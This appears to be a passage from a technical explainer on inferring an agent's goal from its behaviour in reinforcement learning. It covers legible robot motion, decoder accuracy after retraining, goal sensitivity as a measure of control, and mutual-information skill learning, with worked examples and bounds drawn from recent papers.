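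Their experiments show that the list of candidate goals matters. In one, 45 people repeatedly walked down a hallway past a robot coming the other way. They moved more smoothly when the robot signalled which side it would pass on than when it signalled its destination, particularly if it kept updating the choice of side. They also rated the robot as more competent. In a second study with 45 people, legible motion helped people walk smoothly even when they were distracted, though their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

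### What legibility costs

Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, measured the price in nine standard planning domains, such as logistics and stacking blocks, with ten problems in each. Each problem had four candidate goals. For the true goal, a planner generated up to 200 plans, and the method chose the one with the highest legibility after subtracting γ times its length. A simulated observer inferred the goal from the plan. The table compares the chosen plans with the shortest ones, averaged over all domains:

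| Penalty on length, γ | Legibility, relative to the shortest plan | Length, relative to the shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 2.09 |
| 0.01 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Without a length penalty, the final increase in the number of plans, from 100 to 200, raised the legibility ratio from 1.43 to 1.54 but raised the length ratio much more, from 1.47 to 2.09. The legibility figures are ratios of a similarity score, so 1.54 does not mean 54% more correct guesses.

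The results also varied widely between domains, which the averages don't show. When the observer saw complete plans and there was no length penalty, legibility on a campus problem rose by 32%, with plans that were 10% longer. In block stacking it rose by a factor of 2.44, but the plans were more than six times as long because the agent could repeat loops of actions that indicated its goal. In an intrusion-detection domain, no plan was more legible than the shortest one.

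A longer path can still save time if another agent is waiting to learn the goal. In Faria, Melo and Paiva's *TEAMMATES, AM I CLEAR?* (2025), a leader knew which food item to collect next, and a follower had to infer it and help. With a legible leader, the follower identified the item about half a step to one step sooner on small grids and 8 to 17 steps sooner on large ones. The team finished significantly faster on five of the seven grid sizes. When the two agents had to catch moving prey, the legible leader cut the average time from 113 steps to 90 on the smallest grid but made no significant difference on the larger ones. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader that heads straight for the prey gives them less chance to cluster.

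Yammanuru and colleagues planned paths for simulated observers, some friendly and some unfriendly, who could each see only part of the area. With one unfriendly observer, legibility fell from 0.440 for a straight line to 0.266 for the planned path. When the possible goals lay in opposite directions, it fell from 0.676 to 0.234. With a friendly and an unfriendly observer whose views partly overlapped, legibility rose from 0.438 to 0.539 for the friendly one and fell from 0.438 to 0.294 for the unfriendly one. But when the unfriendly observer could see everything the friendly one saw, legibility fell by about 0.04 for both. The paper does not report path lengths.

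These scores apply to an observer who keeps expecting efficient paths. A path with a low score may still carry much information about the goal, because an observer who has watched the planner before might recognise its habits and reverse the guess. Yammanuru and colleagues acknowledge that an observer could learn to spot a repeated deception.

### When the policy changes and the decoder does not

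An observer who has learned an agent's habits has the opposite problem, because retraining can change them. The decoder may then fail even if the agent has improved. Take the earlier robot with the worse door, which reaches A on only 10% of its trips there. Its best decoder guesses B when the robot is in A or B, and A when it is in C. Suppose retraining teaches the robot to open the door, so that it reaches A on 90% of those trips and ends in C on the other 10%:

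| Decoder | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the old policy | 60% | 33.3% |
| Identity decoder | 53.3% | 80% |

The fitted decoder is now no better than blind guessing, but the identity decoder has improved along with the agent. An observer who expects the agent to be retrained often may therefore prefer the identity decoder, even if a fitted decoder is better for the current policy.

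The observer can fail without any change in the agent's success rate, though. On the five-by-five grid, suppose an observer infers the goal from Alice's first move and is right in all 200 calibration episodes. Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees an accuracy of at least 91% with 95% confidence, but only for the policy Alice followed in those episodes. If retraining makes Alice go up first under both goals, the observer's accuracy drops to 50%, while Alice still reaches the right corner in six moves.

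Strouse and colleagues trained a new Bob for each frozen Alice, so their experiment does not measure this kind of failure. The 30% delay remained after Bob had adapted, and a Bob trained on a cooperative Alice could do much worse with a competitive one. DISCERN's decoder stays up to date during training because it keeps learning alongside the policy. But its score is a poor check on goal recovery, since the policy has learned to raise that particular decoder's score. A separate decoder, tested on fresh episodes, gives a fairer measure.

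A basic check of the decoder after the agent is retrained can take as few as 50 episodes, if the observer can still obtain episodes with known commands. Suppose the decoder that was right 60% of the time gets 17 of 50 new episodes right. Hoeffding's inequality puts its current accuracy at no more than about 51% with 95% confidence, which is enough to show that it needs refitting. The check has to use the same evidence as the decoder, so an observer who guesses the goal from the agent's first move must test those guesses, not only guesses based on where the agent ends up.

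## What goal recovery says about control and skill learning

The identity decoder's success rate is also a rough measure of how much control a dispatcher has over where the agent ends up. It overstates that control, because an agent that ignores its orders still sometimes ends in the right room. To measure control, the dispatcher has to subtract the successes that would have happened anyway.

### Goal sensitivity

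Write J(g | g′) for how well the agent attains goal g when the dispatcher commands g′. When the evidence is a single reached state, this is p(S' = g | g′), the entry in row g′ and column g of the confusion table. Modirshanechi and colleagues define *goal sensitivity* as

C = (1/N²) Σ_g Σ_g′ [J(g | g) − J(g | g′)],

which is the average gain in attaining a goal from commanding that goal instead of a randomly drawn one. For the uneven three-room table, the calculation is:

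| Room | Reached when commanded | Reached under a random command | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.233 | 0.167 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.267 | 0.433 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average | **0.633** | **0.333** | **0.300** |

The robot obeys orders for C most reliably, but an order for B makes the most difference, because the robot ends up in C half the time anyway.

The average under a random command is 1/N for any table. The agent ends each episode in exactly one state, so each row adds up to 1, the N² entries add up to N, and their average is 1/N. Average goal-reaching performance J therefore satisfies

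J = C + 1/N.

This is the first part of their Theorem 5.1. It holds for N equally likely goals, whether the observer looks at a fixed step or at a random moment. Since J and C differ only by a constant, a policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

The identity decoder's success rate is therefore also C + 1/N, so an observer can measure control by counting hits, without knowing the rest of the table. The earlier log has 127 hits in 200 episodes, so the estimate of C is 0.635 − 0.333 = 0.302, and C is at least 0.215 with 95% confidence.

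With unequal priors, a high success rate may reflect very little control. If 90% of orders are for A, a robot that always goes to A succeeds 90% of the time with a goal sensitivity of zero. The earlier robot that received this mix of orders and succeeded 73% of the time has a goal sensitivity of only 0.126 when each pair of goals is weighted by its prior probabilities. The remaining 0.604 of its success rate is what it would score if someone shuffled its orders.

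A low goal sensitivity, like the confusion table it comes from, doesn't show whether the agent or its environment is responsible. Modirshanechi and colleagues use C* for the highest goal sensitivity that any policy could achieve from a given starting state. If every action has only one possible outcome, N C* + 1 is the number of states the agent can reach in exactly K steps, and the logarithm of that number is empowerment in its original form.

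C also depends on the list of goals. A robot that can reach any of ten rooms at will has a goal sensitivity of 0.9 if those ten are the only goals, but 0.009 if the list also includes 990 rooms it can't reach.

### What the best decoder measures

Goal sensitivity is the identity decoder's success rate minus 1/N. The Bayes-optimal decoder's success rate gives the same result only if the policy is consistent, because only then do the two decoders succeed equally often. For the rewired robot, the identity decoder succeeds 6.7% of the time, so the goal sensitivity is −0.267, and ordering the robot to a room usually makes it less likely to go there. Using the Bayes-optimal decoder's 63.3% would incorrectly give 0.300.

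That higher figure still describes the control of a dispatcher who knows how the robot responds and gives the order most likely to bring it to the room they want. This has the same effect as reassigning the robot's skills. For the robot with the worse door, goal sensitivity is 0.267 for this dispatcher and 0.200 for one who takes the labels at face value.

### Goals that count when first reached

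When the agent only has to reach the goal at some point within K steps, one path can attain several goals. The scores in a row then need not add up to 1, and the average under a random command is no longer fixed at 1/N. The robot that tours every room attains every goal under every command, so with no discounting its average performance is 1 and its goal sensitivity is 0.

An inequality still holds. A randomly drawn command is the right one once in N draws, and the other draws can't contribute less than zero, so the average under a random command is at least J/N. Therefore C ≤ J − J/N, or

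J ≥ C × N/(N − 1),

with equality only if the agent never attains a goal it was not pursuing.

As a result, the policy with the most control may not be the one that succeeds most often. Suppose only A and B can be goals, the window is two steps long and γ = 1. A robot sent to A goes straight there and stays. To reach B, it can either walk through A, which always works, or jump directly, which works nine times in ten and otherwise leaves it stranded. The two routes compare as follows:

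| Route to B | Success rate | Goal sensitivity | Information in first visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 100% | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| Direct jump | 95% | 0.475 | 1 bit |

Walking through A succeeds more often, but it also reaches A when A is not the commanded goal. Modirshanechi and colleagues use a similar counterexample. They also show that the policy with the highest goal sensitivity falls short of the best possible performance by at most 1 − C* × N/(N − 1). Here that is 5 percentage points, exactly the difference between the two routes.

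What does goal sensitivity say about an observer who sees the first-visit vector F, which records when the agent first reached each state? Let P_g be the distribution of F under command g, and let P be the average of these distributions over all commands. The entry F_g is the agent's score for goal g, so

C = (1/N) Σ_g (average of F_g under P_g − average of F_g under P).

Since F_g lies between 0 and 1, each difference is at most the *total variation distance* between P_g and P, the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality says that the square of this distance is at most half the relative entropy between P_g and P, in nats. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so C² is at most half the average relative entropy. That average is exactly the mutual information between G and F, which gives

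I(G; F) ≥ 2C² nats.

The bound is 0.451 nats, or 0.65 bits, for the direct jump and 0.18 bits for the route through A. Both are below the true value of 1 bit. The bound is even weaker when there are many goals. Because C is always below 1, the bound can never exceed 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, even for an agent that always reaches the commanded goal out of 1,024 and so reveals all 10 bits.

Without discounting, the satisfaction floor of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues is at least as strong. Goal sensitivity, C, is then the hit rate minus the chance hit rate, and the floor is the relative entropy between those two rates. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that this is at least 2C². The floor is 0.78 bits for the direct jump and 0.42 bits for the route through A.

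An upper bound on the information needs more than consistency. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove one under three extra assumptions. For every deadline, the agent must be at least as likely to reach a goal in time when commanded to pursue it as under a random command. Every possible value of F_g must have a probability of at least η under random commands. And the first visits to other states must add, on average, at most ε nats to what the first visit to the commanded goal reveals. Then

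I(G; F) ≤ 4C / (ηΔ²) + ε,

where Δ is the smallest gap between two possible values of F_g. This bound is too loose to be much use in practice. With K = 4, γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the first term is about 6,100 C nats. Three goals can provide at most 1.1 nats, so the bound says nothing unless C is below about 0.0002. The paper itself leaves open which kind of information best suits goals with a time window.

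### Skills that an observer can tell apart

*Mutual-information skill learning* trains an agent without goals or external rewards. The setup resembles DISCERN's, but the policy receives a randomly drawn skill number Z instead of a goal, and Z has no meaning before training. The reward is log q(Z | S'), where S' is the record of the agent's behaviour that the decoder q sees, so training raises I(Z; S'). *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) describes a second stage in which the agent reuses these skills for a task, for example by reaching goals directly or by learning when to use each skill.

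According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), the decoder in Variational Intrinsic Control uses the final state of each skill, while decoders in other methods use states along the way or the whole trajectory.

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) reports that simulated robots learned to walk and jump this way. In several benchmarks, one of the skills solved the task even though training had never used the task's reward. In *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, agents trained on 57 Atari games for 250 million steps without rewards, then for 100,000 steps with them. They reached human-level scores on 12 of the games, although the method also used a separate technique for adapting quickly to new rewards.

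Why should skills that are easy to identify help an agent reach goals? For a single reached state and a fixed start, the skill that most often ends in a state is both the dispatcher's best way to reach it and the observer's best guess on seeing it. With N_z equally likely skills and N equally likely goals, it follows that

goal-reaching success = (N_z / N) × the best observer's success at naming the skill.

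If there are as many skills as states, the two success rates are equal. If a robot has ten skills, each always ending in its own room of a 100-room building, an observer can name the skill every time, but the dispatcher can reach a randomly chosen room only 10% of the time.

The objective also requires little of skills beyond being distinguishable. If every point counts as a goal, ten skills that stop at points a centimetre apart in a corridor score the same as ten that end in different rooms, because they are equally easy to tell apart. Zheng and colleagues note that maximising information between skills and states may leave much of the state space unexplored, and *COLLIE* (2026) warns that it can produce static behaviour. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) therefore adds competitive games to training, so that the agent learns to prefer useful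 movements over others that are just as distinguishable.

### From skills to goals

Training maximises information, and information only limits the observer's success rate to a range. To connect the two, Modirshanechi and colleagues assume a fixed map f that assigns each goal g a skill f(g). The goal determines the skill, and once the skill is known, the goal says nothing more about how the agent will behave. So

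I(G; S') = I(Z; S'),

as long as both sides use the mix of skills that the dispatcher's orders produce. The bounds for single reached states then carry over from goals to skills.

The mix of skills can change between training and use, however. Training draws every skill equally often, while the dispatcher may use some skills for many goals and others for none. Let δ be the total variation distance between the dispatcher's mix and an even one, which is also the share of episodes that would have to switch skills to make the mix even. By Proposition 6.1, the information during training and the information in use differ by at most

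h(δ) + δ log₂(N²(N − 1)) bits,

where N is the number of values S' can take and must be at least the number of skills. If every skill serves the same number of equally likely goals, δ is zero and there is no gap. With 1,024 possible states, the gap is at most 0.4 bits for δ = 1% and 3.5 bits for δ = 10%. By δ = 31% the limit exceeds 10 bits, the most that any table of this size can provide, so it says nothing.

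The paper suggests using δ to spot skills that look diverse in training but contribute little because the dispatcher rarely selects them. But a high δ doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. In the 100-room building, the robot with ten skills can't reach 90 of the rooms, and the dispatcher has to assign orders for those rooms to some skill. If it spreads them evenly, the final room carries 3.32 bits about the goal, the same as in training. If it assigns them all to one skill, δ is 81% and the information falls to 0.72 bits. The robot reaches 10% of its goals either way.

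### Different paths to the same endpoint

The benefits of skill learning also depend on giving the decoder the right evidence. Suppose a robot has three skills. Each one takes it from its dock to a different room, A, B or C, and back to the dock at step 2. The candidate goals are the three rooms and the dock. For each goal, the dispatcher chooses the skill most likely to attain it:

| Definition of success | Matching evidence | Information about the skill | Success rate | Goal sensitivity |
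|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal within two steps | First visits | 1.585 bits | 100% | 0.5 |
| Be at the goal at step 2 | Final state | 0 bits | 25% | 0 |

A decoder given the whole path identifies the skill every time, so training on paths would give this robot a perfect score. But the robot always finishes at the dock, so no mapping from goals to skills can make it finish anywhere else. Its 25% success rate comes entirely from orders to go to the dock. The same skills are ideal for a dispatcher who only needs the robot to visit each room.

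Modirshanechi and colleagues use an extreme case of this kind to argue that designers should train skills on the same kind of evidence they will later use to judge success. Training on whole paths might still produce skills with different endpoints, but the objective does not favour them.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the method from *Diversity is All You Need* tries by default to keep two skills from visiting the same state. This discourages skills from sharing a dock, but it also discourages the agent from learning several routes to one place, which it might need if a door sticks.

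### What earlier theory had established

Several earlier results linked skill learning to control, each for a particular method or kind of task. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* showed that ordinary goal-reaching training, which uses a fixed decoder, maximises a lower bound on mutual information. The paper also tested a decoder that learns how precisely the reached state indicates each part of the goal. When random forces disturbed one of two directions of movement, the decoder learned a spread of 1.65 for that direction and 0.37 for the other, so its uncertainty showed which direction the agent could control.

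*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) explains why a fixed decoder can be easier to train with. Early in training, all skills visit similar states near the start, so a learned decoder can't tell them apart and gives them all similarly low rewards. A fixed decoder rewards each skill for approaching its own target from the beginning of training. But a designer has to choose the range of targets, and a poor choice leaves the agent with too few skills or many redundant ones.

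Another test of the skills is whether they prepare an agent for any reward, not just for reaching states. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves that each skill found by maximising I(Z; S') is optimal for some reward, but that there are generally no more distinct skills than states. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are at most 10 skills, while up to 1,024 behaviours could each be optimal for some reward. This limit matters less for goal-reaching, which needs at most one skill per state from a fixed start. The paper also proves that the skills' average distribution over states is the best starting point for adapting to the worst-case reward, though only for an idealised learner that can adjust its state distribution directly.

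In *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a method introduced by Zheng and colleagues, the decoder's internal features match the environment's true state variables up to a linear transformation. The proof requires, among other conditions, that an ideal decoder could identify the skill from any two consecutive states. The result helps explain why such training produces useful features, but it doesn't establish how often the agent will reach a goal.

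Modirshanechi and colleagues add an analysis that covers several definitions of success at once and does not assume that each goal has its own skill. They assume finite sets of states, actions and skills, while many practical tasks involve continuous positions and speeds. They expect the link between performance and control to extend to continuous spaces under suitable conditions, but they are less confident about the link to skill learning.

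They also assume that every state is a possible goal and that a goal specifies the whole state. If a dispatcher cares only about which room the robot is in, skills that differ only in the robot's final speed would raise the mutual information without helping the dispatcher. The paper suggests measuring I(Z; φ(S')) instead, where φ keeps only the features that matter to the goal, but it doesn't work out the theory.

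The paper contains no experiments. Its advice to match training evidence to the definition of success rests on proofs and constructed examples, which don't show how much a mismatch reduces performance in practice. Researchers could measure this by training otherwise identical agents on final states, random-time states and whole paths, then testing each agent under all three definitions of success.
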